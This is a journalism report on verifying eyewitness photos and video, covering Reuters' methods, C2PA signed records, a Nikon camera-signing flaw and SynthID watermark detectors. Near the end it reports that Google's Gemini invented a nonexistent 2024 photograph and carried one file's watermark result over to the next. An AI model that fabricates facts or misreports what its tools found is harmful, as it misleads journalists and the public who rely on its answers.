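# How far AI can be trusted to verify eyewitness photos, video and testimony

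## What it takes to verify eyewitness media

Eyewitness media are the photos, videos, audio recordings and accounts that people at an event supply to a news organisation they do not work for. News organisations depend on them because their own staff are seldom there when something happens. Reuters, the world's largest news agency, has about 2,600 journalists in some 200 locations and still needs photos and videos from strangers' phones to cover earthquakes and shootings. Reuters (2026) says there are hundreds of photos and videos a day, of which its verification team might validate and publish a dozen. Software now does some of the checking, and how much it helps depends on what remains to be established about the item.

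### The questions about one clip

Suppose an account on X posts a short video captioned as tonight's riot in Paris. A verifier has to ask whether the file is genuine, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody has altered it since. The verifier also has to ask whether this post is the clip's first appearance or a copy of something older, who filmed it, where and when they filmed it, and whether it shows what the caption claims. Answering one of these questions can help with the others but does not settle them.

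*Verifying Online Information*, a handbook from First Draft, a former training organisation for journalists, teaches much the same list under the headings provenance, source, date, location and motivation. It tells reporters to check first whether the event happened. Before studying a video of angry queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, for example, a reporter should find out whether anyone is reporting trouble there. The next step is to find the original, because a reporter who studies a copy may get the author, date and place wrong.

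The handbook also distinguishes the person who posts a clip from the person who filmed it. If someone in Cairo records a video and sends it to a friend in Paris who puts it online, the witness is the person in Cairo. The time on the post is when the clip was uploaded, which may be hours or years after it was filmed.

Journalists can confirm that a clip is authentic, and where and when it was filmed, and still not know whether it shows what people claim. Poynter (2026) describes how journalists at *The Minnesota Star Tribune* analysed bystander videos of the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal officers in Minneapolis. They aligned footage from different angles using the spikes that each gunshot left in the audio. In Good's case, they did not doubt the footage, the place or the day, but they could not confirm whether the officer who fired then left the scene. They could recognise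 his haircut from one video to the next, but he was out of view for a few frames between clips, so they held back the claim that he had left.

### How Reuters works through an item

Where possible, Reuters starts by finding whoever took the photo or video, confirming their identity and trying to interview them. That person can sometimes provide the original file too. This matters because social media platforms compress uploads and strip out their metadata, the details a phone or camera writes into a file, such as the time, device and coordinates.

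A mudslide video from the New Year's Day earthquake in Ishikawa Prefecture, Japan, shows how the steps fit together. According to Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success*, a guide that promotes the agency's service, the team reached the person who had filmed the slide and obtained the original video, which had coordinates in its metadata. People can alter metadata to fake a place, a camera or a time, so the team also checked records that did not come from the person filming. The United States Geological Survey had confirmed a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in the prefecture. Buildings, trees, fencing and hills in the video matched Google Street View. A satellite image from the following day showed a mudslide at the coordinates.

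That case is strong because the records are independent. A hoaxer can easily type false coordinates into a file, but cannot easily alter a satellite company's archive to show a landslide. Depending on the item, Reuters also checks footage against weather reports, the direction of shadows (which gives the time of day), official and media accounts, and other eyewitnesses' pictures of the same scene from another angle.

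The team also runs every photo and video through several AI detection tools. Reuters says these tools are useful for finding traces the eye would miss but are "not foolproof", and that the team sometimes cannot draw a firm conclusion from them. The steps Reuters lists for Ishikawa do not include an AI detector.

Journalists decide whether to publish eyewitness media on evidence that may be incomplete. First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2015) grades each step in traffic-light colours because full confidence in every aspect of an eyewitness video is rarely possible. In January 2026, editors at *The New York Times* could not fully verify a picture, shared by President Trump, of the captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and published it with an explanation. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* quotes the newspaper's Meaghan Looram: "currently there is no tool that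 unequivocally verifies images."

### Authentication and verification

This procedure involves both authentication and verification. Authentication establishes that a file is what someone says it is, such as a camera recording rather than a generated image, while verification establishes that the claim attached to it is true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, makes this distinction and compares authentication to the rule in American courts that a party must show an exhibit to be what the party claims it is. A court can admit a letter as authentic and still find that its contents are false.

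One example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school. An investigator has to do real work to show that the picture is a genuine photograph, and that still doesn't prove that the metal came from an Iranian missile, or that it fell at that school on the day in question. A cryptographic record from the camera could confirm which device took the picture and how someone edited it afterwards, but not where the missile came from.

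Shaar-Yashuv (2026), in *A missile fragment in a schoolyard*, tells the story behind the actual photograph, which she took for *The New York Times* in March 2026. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, used his knowledge of what missiles look like to narrow the remnant to two Iranian variants of the same older missile, the Ghadr and the Emad. Schellmann and colleagues place the school in Israel, but the photograph's caption places it in Peduel, a settlement in the West Bank. Authenticating the file would not have revealed this difference.

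In a video from the same war, the location could be verified more firmly than the weapon. In March 2026 the Iranian state agency Mehr released seven seconds of footage of a missile hitting a compound in Minab, where an earlier strike had destroyed a girls' school. *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that NPR, the American public broadcaster, traced the camera's position to a housing development across the street. Many details matched, including the sign at the entrance to a clinic. The research group Bellingcat had already found the location. Lewis thought the weapon was consistent with an American Tomahawk and inconsistent with known Iranian designs, but the picture quality made a precise identification difficult. Mehr's obvious interest in blaming the United States was a reason to check the clip, but the checks confirmed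 the location.

Brumfiel also treated the local detail as a sign that the video was authentic, since AI-made videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific place unless it was a famous one. That argument deserves less weight now, because by August Reuters was warning that people feed photographs of real places and events into AI generators to make their fakes more convincing. If the buildings in a clip match a real place, that is still good evidence of which place the clip depicts, but it is weaker evidence that the clip was filmed there.

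### Kinds of false item

Unrest in France in October 2026 led to several sorts of false picture within a fortnight. One showed an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly stripped and robbed by rioters. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that the image was entirely AI-generated and that no official report confirmed such an attack (*Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI*, 2026). Another showed protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags at the Eiffel Tower. Full Fact pointed to an invisible watermark and several visual glitches in that image (*Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower*, 2026). Searching for an earlier original cannot expose a wholly generated image, because no original exists. The search finds nothing, just as it does for a genuine photo taken ten minutes ago.

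Other items are only partly AI-generated. A post on X paired two pictures of a woman, one with a "Refugees welcome here" sign, implying that she had carried it at the French protests. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) found an AI watermark in the picture with the sign and traced it to a stock photograph, taken in London in June 2016, of a different woman in the same blue sweater among the same signs. The other picture would have passed a check on its own, because it was a real frame from a video of the October unrest, in which the woman argued with a crowd and held no sign.

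A photo with a small alteration may pass checks of place and date. In January 2026 the White House posted an image of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The arrest and the setting were real, and only her expression was false, an alteration that a *Star Tribune* reporter quoted by Poynter attributed to AI. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an Associated Press fact check, exposed the alteration by comparing the image with a version that the Homeland Security secretary had posted 33 minutes earlier. The badge of the person behind her and the lights through the curtain were in the same positions in both, so the two images showed the same moment.

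Enhancement software sharpens a real picture by filling in detail that the camera never recorded. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reported that, after the shooting of Alex Pretti, an enhanced frame from a bystander's video spread so widely that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it in the US Senate. One officer in the frame had no head. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared it with the original and found that a man's boot had turned into something like a jagged rock and that a leg had blended into a gun. Some users took the object in Pretti's hand for a weapon, but verified footage showed that it was a phone.

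An AI-enhanced frame looks consistent with other footage of the event, at least at a glance, because the general shapes are right. The invented details are in areas where the original is too blurred to check them. An AI detector might well flag such a frame, and correctly, but an editor would be wrong to conclude that the shooting never happened.

A watermark detector can't catch a photo edited by hand in ordinary software, because no AI generator was involved to add a watermark. A classifier trained to recognise AI output may also have little to detect. First Draft's 2015 guide describes an older method, which is to run a reverse image search. If the search returns similar pictures that share some identical features, the item may be a composite of two photographs. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of misinformation that fact-checkers had examined, warns that simple manipulations are not necessarily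 easy to detect.

The last kind is real, unaltered footage with a false caption. A video of traders with designer bags and football shirts circulated as proof that people were selling goods looted in France. Full Fact's *Video shows street vendors in Spain* (2026) placed it on Gran Vía in Madrid and found it online from at least 29 September, before the looting. The same month, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covered six-year-old footage. Authentication cannot expose a false caption. The footage's signed record, if it has one, could be valid and its AI-detection score low, and both results would be correct. Only searching for earlier copies or checking the place and date can expose it. People also put false captions on video game footage. According to Reuters, during a border conflict between India and Pakistan in 2020, people shared a clip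 from the game *Arma 2* as a military strike.

False context has historically been the more common problem. In the data behind *AMMeBa*, which end in late 2023, it outnumbered altered content among fact-checked images, even as AI images increased quickly. *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly count by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO)'s network of fact-checkers, has more recent figures. Of 1,525 cases in September 2026, 235 (15%) involved material made or manipulated with AI. The count covers false claims of every sort, so the other 85% are not all old videos, but testing only for AI would not have helped a newsroom with most of these cases.

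### What the automated checks can answer

Each automated check bears on some of the verifier's questions and leaves others alone.

- Content Credentials, signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, can show which device made the file and how someone edited it.
- A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that certain AI generators place in their output, so a find is evidence that one of those generators made or altered the file.
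- A classifier, trained on real and AI-made examples, gives a score that bears on whether the file is genuine, though what the score is worth depends on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency.
- Reverse image search looks for matching or similar pictures online and so tests whether this is the item's first appearance.
- A metadata reader displays the time, device and coordinates in a file, which help with when and where if nobody has changed them.
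- Geolocation models propose where someone took a picture from what is visible in it.
- Shadow calculators such as SunCalc test the claimed time of day against the position of the sun.
- Chatbots that accept images will offer an answer to any of the questions, including whether the picture shows what the caption claims.

Current tools give the least help in establishing who filmed an item. Schellmann and colleagues judge them better at checking content than at checking whether the person presenting it is who they claim to be.

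### False alarms, misses and base rates

A check can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a genuine item that the check reports as AI-made, altered or misattributed. People raise false alarms too. Shaar-Yashuv relates that when Meitar Cohen, a teaching assistant at the school in Peduel, received a picture of the missile fragment, she thought AI had made it, but her daughter recognised the place at once. A miss is a fake, altered or misattributed item that the check reports as genuine. Senator Durbin's staff made this error with the enhanced frame. A newsroom would have made it too if it had cleared the Madrid video because an AI detector found nothing, even though the detector was right that the video was not AI-made.

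If a news organisation misses a fake, it publishes something untrue under its own name. If it mistakes real evidence for a fake, it discards that evidence, perhaps the only footage of a killing, and may brand an honest witness a faker. This mistake also helps anyone who wants to dismiss the event. Schellmann and colleagues note that calling a genuine report machine-made takes almost no effort and does damage even though the claim is false.

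The chance that an item flagged by a detector is actually fake depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the items checked. A detector whose alarms are mostly right in a newsroom that receives mostly fakes can produce mostly false alarms in one that receives almost none, because there it has few fakes to catch and many genuine items to flag by mistake.

Newsrooms rarely know this number. The 15% from EDMO cannot stand in for it, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, and many of those claims do not come from supposed eyewitnesses. The number also cannot be inferred from the dozen items that Reuters publishes out of hundreds, because an item the team cannot confirm may be genuine. The share probably also varies with the story, so a figure from a quiet week would be a poor guide to the first hours of a riot.

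## Signed records of capture and editing

A signed record avoids part of the base-rate problem, because anyone can check by calculation whether a file still matches its record, and the result doesn't depend on how many fakes are in circulation.

The main open standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). People often call the standard "C2PA" too. Schellmann and colleagues list Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and various newsrooms among its supporters.

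### What the record contains

The coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls each record a manifest. A manifest begins with a series of statements, called assertions, about such things as the camera model or the edits, and it usually includes a thumbnail of the picture. One assertion must contain a hash of the file, a short string computed from the file's bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second file that matches. The hash therefore ties the manifest to one exact file, and even a smaller copy of the same picture won't match.

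The camera lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number paired with a public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the claim has not changed since. The camera embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the JPEG.

A signature proves little if nobody knows whose key made it, so the manifest also includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority states who holds the key. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technology to new inventions, and its certificates follow the X.509 standard. heise online's *Photo news* compares the arrangement to the padlock in a web browser, which also depends on a certificate that must be renewed and can be revoked.

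The coalition publishes a trust list of certificate authorities. A validator, the program that checks a manifest, tries to trace the signer's certificate back to an authority on that list. The C2PA specification calls a manifest "Valid" if it is intact and its signature checks out, and "Trusted" if the certificate also traces back to the list. An editor who sees the word "valid" therefore still needs to check who signed the manifest. Some validators may also let a newsroom keep its own list of signers, which could include a freelancer whose camera its staff already know.

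### One photograph from camera to website

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that signs its files. The file leaves the camera with one manifest. An editor then opens it in a program that supports the standard, crops it and lightens the shadows. The camera's hash can't match the edited file, so the program validates the camera's manifest and then writes a second one with a list of the edits, a hash of the new file and a new signature. The program keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", along with the result of the validation.

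If the website's publishing system then makes a smaller copy, it has to add its own manifest. A reader's validator can compare only the newest hash with the file on the screen. It can still check the camera's signature, but without the original file, the reader has to trust that the editing program started from the picture the camera signed and listed every change.

The specification gives the validator a standard code for each thing that can go wrong.

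| What happened | What the validator reports |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed a pixel after the last signature | The file does not match its hash: `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`, or `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch` with the hashing method recommended for JPEGs |
| Somebody rewrote a statement, such as the camera model | The statement does not match its hash in the claim: `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
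| Somebody removed the manifest | There is nothing to validate. If the file points to an online copy that is unavailable: `manifest.inaccessible` |
| The certificate does not lead back to a trust list | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| The authority withdrew the certificate, and the validator checked | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked`, a failure |
| The authority withdrew the certificate, but the validator did not go online to check | `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped`, which counts as information and not as a failure |

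A mismatch shows that the file and the manifest don't belong together, but not why. A forger may have painted something out, an ordinary program may have saved a smaller copy, or the validator may have found the wrong manifest. Removing the manifest altogether triggers no warning, so a forger would do better to delete it than to leave a mismatched one in place.

### What a valid signature proves

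A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements about a file, and that nobody has since changed those statements or the parts of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that the statements are true. The specification leaves that judgement to the viewer, who can weigh the signer's identity with other evidence.

The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the file. The claim lists the signer's own assertions separately from those the signer only gathered, such as information that a person typed in. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page from a camera manual, lists the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer among the details its cameras can record. If the owner entered the photographer's name, the specification would class it as a gathered assertion.

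A camera may write its coordinates into the file's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest. The hash may not cover that metadata, and even when it does, the signer is not responsible for the location. The signer states where the picture was made only if the camera copies the coordinates into its own assertions in the manifest.

An outside authority can add a trusted timestamp, which shows that the signature existed by a certain time. The photograph may be older than that, but not newer. An offline camera can instead record the time from its own clock, but the specification treats that time as unverified.

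Above all, the signature can't show what was in front of the lens. A camera will sign a picture of a staged arrest just as it would sign one of a real arrest. It will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made image, and that record is correct, because a camera did take the photograph. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can verify that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a display. This helps detect photographs of screens but not staged scenes, because the actors are also three-dimensional.

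A valid record may even show that a picture is not a photograph, so an editor has to read the record and not just look for a badge. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and TikTok's detectors look for C2PA data as well as hidden watermarks when they check for material made with their own companies' AI tools.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

The system also relies on a camera signing only pictures that it took. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. According to Nikon, owners could request a certificate through its cloud service and load it onto the camera. By 4 September the company had confirmed a fault.

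Photographer Adam Horshack found the flaw using two Nikon Z6III bodies, one of which had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he took a picture with the uncertified body and moved the memory card to the certified one. He then switched to multiple-exposure mode, which blends two frames and lets the photographer choose a raw file already on the card as the first. He left the lens cap on for the second frame, so it was black and added nothing. The certified camera signed the blended image, which passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard. *Content Inauthentication*, an article on a site for users of Nikon's Z cameras, explains that the camera did not check whether the raw file was authentic.

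That first picture was a photograph of a screenshot, which any signing camera might have taken. Horshack's next one was more serious because no camera had photographed the image, even on a screen. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* includes his account of how he used Google's Gemini to generate an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and grafted it onto a raw file from the uncertified camera. The certified camera signed that too. The cryptography was intact, with a matching hash and a genuine signature, but the signature falsely implied that this camera had photographed a scene.

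Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. A certificate authority cannot change files that people have already signed and copied. It can only record that it has withdrawn a certificate, and validators have to check that record through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The signing software can also fetch the certificate's status when it signs and attach it to the manifest, so that a validator can check it offline.

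Under the specification's rules, a certificate counts as good at the time of signing if a trusted timestamp shows that the signature was made before the certificate was withdrawn. This is sensible when somebody steals a key, because the owner's earlier signatures are still genuine. It works badly for a flaw that was there from the start, because a "good" status that the camera fetched before anyone knew of the flaw is no reassurance.

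Nikon's withdrawal of its certificates did not take full effect. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera with a certificate already installed could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which would remove the certificate. Validation tools could check for withdrawn certificates but did not do so by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced the check, the tools rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to make the check automatic.

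The tools had some basis for skipping the online query, which the C2PA specification makes optional because it can reveal to an observer which item somebody is examining. A newsroom holding a leaked photograph has good reason to worry about that. For most eyewitness pictures the check is worth making, and an editor should find out whether the newsroom's validator makes it, since a manifest can be rated Trusted even if the check was skipped.

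Nikon told honest photographers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so a validator that checks for withdrawal now rejects genuine photographs as well as the pug image. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. C2PA launched a conformance programme in late 2025 to help ensure that products displaying a Content Credentials badge handle the data accurately.

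### Keeping the record inside a newsroom

A newsroom's own software can remove even a sound record. Schellmann and colleagues describe an unnamed news organisation that was among the first to adopt C2PA. Its ingest software, which brings pictures into the system, stripped the manifests, and staff had to persuade the vendor to address the problem. When the archive vendor later moved to a cloud-based product, staff thought the manifests had gone again. The manifests were intact, but staff had to keep testing because a vendor's change could undo their work.

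By July 2026 the organisation could preserve manifests for in-house use, but its publishing system did not support them, so pictures lost their records before readers saw them. Readers still had to take the organisation's word for the history of its pictures. Some vendors are adding support for the standard. In September 2026 blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reported that Fotoware, a Norwegian company that sells archive software, had done so.

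The ingest fault is more serious for eyewitness media, because a witness might send a signed original and the newsroom's own system would destroy the evidence on arrival. Staff should validate the file as received, and keep an untouched copy, before any other software opens it.

### The danger to sources

Publishing the full record can be dangerous. Schellmann and colleagues warn that it may reveal the location of an anonymous source or the reporter, and that it may violate privacy law in some jurisdictions. Authoritarian governments could use manifests to track reporters. The specification describes a signature, which protects the manifest's statements against alteration but does not hide them from outsiders, although the Princeton report calls the manifest encrypted.

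The standard allows redaction. A later program can delete an assertion, such as one containing coordinates, from the camera's manifest. It must record that something was removed and what type of information it was, and it may not delete the list of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the file. This suits a newsroom that wants to show that a picture came from a real camera but not reveal where its source was standing. But the coordinates may also be in the ordinary metadata, which the newsroom has to clear separately, and the original on the witness's phone still contains the deleted information.

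Some news organisations avoid the risk by sending photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't make signed records. Their pictures then look less reliable beside signed ones, though they may come from the places where evidence is hardest to get.

### Why most eyewitness media arrives without a record

Few witnesses are likely to be carrying a camera that signs what it records. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony had opened the service to individual photographers by December 2026, but they have to buy a licence and it covers only still images. It would not cover a bystander's phone video of a shooting.

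Apple has added signing to a phone, though outside C2PA. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the iPhone 18 Pro has a camera mode that signs the data at the sensor and develops the picture on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026), Apple promises that the result is a real photograph, taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. Developers objected that somebody could still photograph a screen, and that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Reference Image is also a separate mode on the newest expensive phones, and a frightened witness may not think to select it.

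Social media platforms then remove many of the records that do exist, along with the rest of a file's metadata. Schellmann and colleagues give no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much survives on any one service. Verification specialists have long asked platforms to keep the data attached, but the social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to. A newsroom therefore cannot infer from a company's role in the coalition what data a clip downloaded from its platform will contain.

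The standard lets a validator recover a lost manifest if somebody has stored a copy of it in a repository. The validator searches for the manifest using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a set of features computed from the picture that survives resizing. The exact hash still won't match a compressed picture, so the editor can compare the picture with a record of the original, which may include a thumbnail, but has no proof that the picture is unaltered. It is simpler to ask the witness for the original file, as Reuters did in Ishikawa, because that file may still have its record.

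A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of fakery. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 genuine pictures and 100 fakes. Two of the genuine pictures still have a camera's signed record, and none of the fakes does. Of the 198 pictures without a record, 100 are fake, so a missing record raises the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to about 50.5%.

If a newsroom's own photographers all use signing cameras and their files normally arrive with records intact, a picture from one of them without a record does need an explanation. Even then, the newsroom should check its ingest software first.

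## Invisible watermarks in AI-made media

Unlike a signed record, an invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it remains when a platform strips the metadata. The AI generator changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a matching detector can often find the pattern later, even in a screenshot. The watermark fact-checkers see most often is probably Google DeepMind's SynthID. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google has put it in more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023.

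### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking system that uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image from any generator and returns a nearly identical copy containing the watermark. The decoder takes any image and computes a score, which is higher the more the image looks watermarked. The decoder doesn't need the unmarked original, which a newsroom wouldn't have.

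Google trains the two networks to work as a pair. The encoder marks an image, a program crops, compresses or rotates the copy, and the decoder has to tell the result from an unmarked image that went through similar changes. In the paper's notation, training looks for the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* that minimise

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random change such as a crop, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over many images and changes. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for finding one that isn't there. The final condition keeps the visible difference d between the image and its marked copy below a small limit, ε. A higher limit would let the mark survive more severe changes, but people would start to see it.

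The watermark can also hold a short message, which can show which company's generator made the image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, stores 136 bits.

### From a score to an answer

To decide whether a score indicates a watermark, Google needs to know how high unmarked images score by chance. Suppose it runs the decoder on 9,999 unmarked images, and four score at least as high as the picture a journalist has submitted. The paper's formula adds one to each number, giving 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If Google accepts false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, this result is below the cut-off of 0.001, so the detector reports a mark. If 30 images had scored that high, the result would have been 0.0031, and the detector would not have reported a mark.

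A second test compares the picture with images that do have the mark. A heavily edited picture may fit either group, and the system can then decline to answer. The 0.1% false-alarm rate also depends on the comparison set. If a newsroom mostly receives screenshots of compressed video and Google's set contains few of them, the newsroom's rate could be higher or lower.

Gowal and colleagues tested the SynthID-O watermark on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday changes, including crops, filters, noise and overlaid text. They set the detection cut-off so that false alarms averaged 0.1% under the harshest versions of those changes. The decoder found the watermark in every unaltered photograph, in 99.98% after changes of random strength, and in 99.72% after the harshest changes. Its lowest detection rate was 98.06%, for harsh combinations of changes. The best competing system in the comparison detected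 83.37% of its own watermarks at the harshest settings.

These are Google's results for its own product, and they measure how well the mark survives ordinary wear, not deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. They also come from the partner version. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), the documentation for the public detector gives no accuracy rates. According to the documentation's FAQ, the detector does, in very rare cases, report a mark in a file that never had one.

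Very rare errors can still add up. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and its Gemini chatbot handle more than a million requests a day, and a 0.1% error rate on a million unmarked files would produce 1,000 false alarms.

Small trials outside the laboratory have found misses that one would not expect from the published rates. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's checker recognised an image from ChatGPT but not a screenshot of it. EBU Spotlight found that Google's system missed a Google AI image after it was photographed on a screen. These trials are too few to give a miss rate, but newsrooms often receive screenshots and photos of screens.

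### Whose output the detectors recognise

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Until then only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it. At launch the site recognised watermarked output from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google said support for Apple would follow "soon".

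The website covers more than the tools fact-checkers used before. Gemini recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's page recognises only OpenAI's, although both companies use SynthID (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). When eWeek's reporter gave Gemini an image from ChatGPT, Gemini found nothing. Gemini was the wrong tool for the file, but a hurried editor could easily have taken the result to mean that the image was not AI-made.

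Other companies have watermarks of their own, so a newsroom may have to try several detectors.

| Detector | Whose output it recognises | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector website | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini app | Google | Images, video under 90 seconds, audio under an hour |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio |
| Meta's detector | Meta, which uses its own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
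| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other tools from their owner, ByteDance | Images, video |

These tools don't suit a large agency that receives hundreds of items a day. Google sets daily limits on its website and bans bulk checking by software, while Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours, which could be a concern for a newsroom checking a leaked picture.

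### Why a mark tells more than its absence

If the SynthID detector finds a mark, AI was very probably involved, because unmarked images seldom score high enough to be flagged. If it finds none, the picture may be genuine, but it may also come from a generator that wasn't adding SynthID marks when it made the picture, or editing may have removed the mark.

In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tried the website on a picture of President Trump and Texas attorney general Ken Paxton with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. The picture came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which is not a partner. The website correctly found no SynthID mark. It reported that a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture and warned that another company's AI might have.

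That wording is better than the explanation in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for Gemini, which states that a missing mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the file. Further down, the same page states that the detector may not find a mark after many alterations.

The value of a clean result, meaning that the detector finds no watermark, depends on which generators people are using. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 genuine pictures and 100 AI-made ones, half of the AI-made pictures have a watermark, and the detector finds 49 of those 50. Of the 151 pictures with clean results, 51 are AI-made, so a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 34%. But if hoaxers prefer generators that add no watermark, perhaps only five of the 100 AI-made pictures have one. Even if the detector finds all five, a clean result lowers the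 chance only to about 49%. An editor looking at one picture can't tell which situation applies.

### The McConnell pictures

In July 2026 a watermark helped fact-checkers quickly assess a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky. He had gone into hospital on 14 June and had made few public appearances since. The picture, which spread on X and Reddit, seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it and concluded that AI had generated it.

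Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, found that the photo's SynthID watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools, although SynthID is Google's technology. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived when people shared the photo as screenshots.

This took some luck. OpenAI had adopted SynthID only in May, so an image made with ChatGPT in April would not have had the watermark. Whoever made the hospital picture also happened to use a generator that adds it.

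On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. People on X said that it was AI-made or dated from a 2023 hospital stay. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) found no earlier copy online, and several forensic experts who examined the picture found no evidence of AI generation. A watermark detector could have supported the doubters if it had found a mark, but finding none would not have shown that they were wrong.

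### Errors of the detector and errors of the chatbot

Until October 2026, most people could check for Google's watermark only through Google's own products, and Google directed them to Gemini. Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would look for the watermark and then "use its own reasoning" to write a response. A wrong answer can therefore come from either the detector or the chatbot reporting its result.

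In his article, Novak describes using Google's AI to make another version of the golf-course picture and giving it to Gemini, which correctly labeled it AI-generated or edited. But Gemini added that the original photograph, without the mascot, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak could find no such photograph. A reporter who relied on the whole answer would have left out the mascot but still reported an invented meeting between two politicians.

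In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk describes a more systematic fault that Lead Stories found. After Gemini gave contradictory answers about one video during a fact-check, Schenk made his own test files so that he would know the right answers. He took a photo and a video with a phone camera, and generated an image and a video with Gemini. In two chats he uploaded a real file and then an AI-made one of the same type, and in two others he reversed the order. After each upload, he asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

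In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. It reported a real photo as AI-made when it followed an AI image, and an AI image as having no watermark when it followed a real photo. Testing both orders makes the result convincing, because a detector that found too many watermarks, or too few, would not have produced both errors. Colleagues got the same pattern with other files. Schenk suspected that Gemini was mixing up the results after calling the detector, and he advised starting a new chat for each file. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the fact-checkers' own tests appeared to confirm this.

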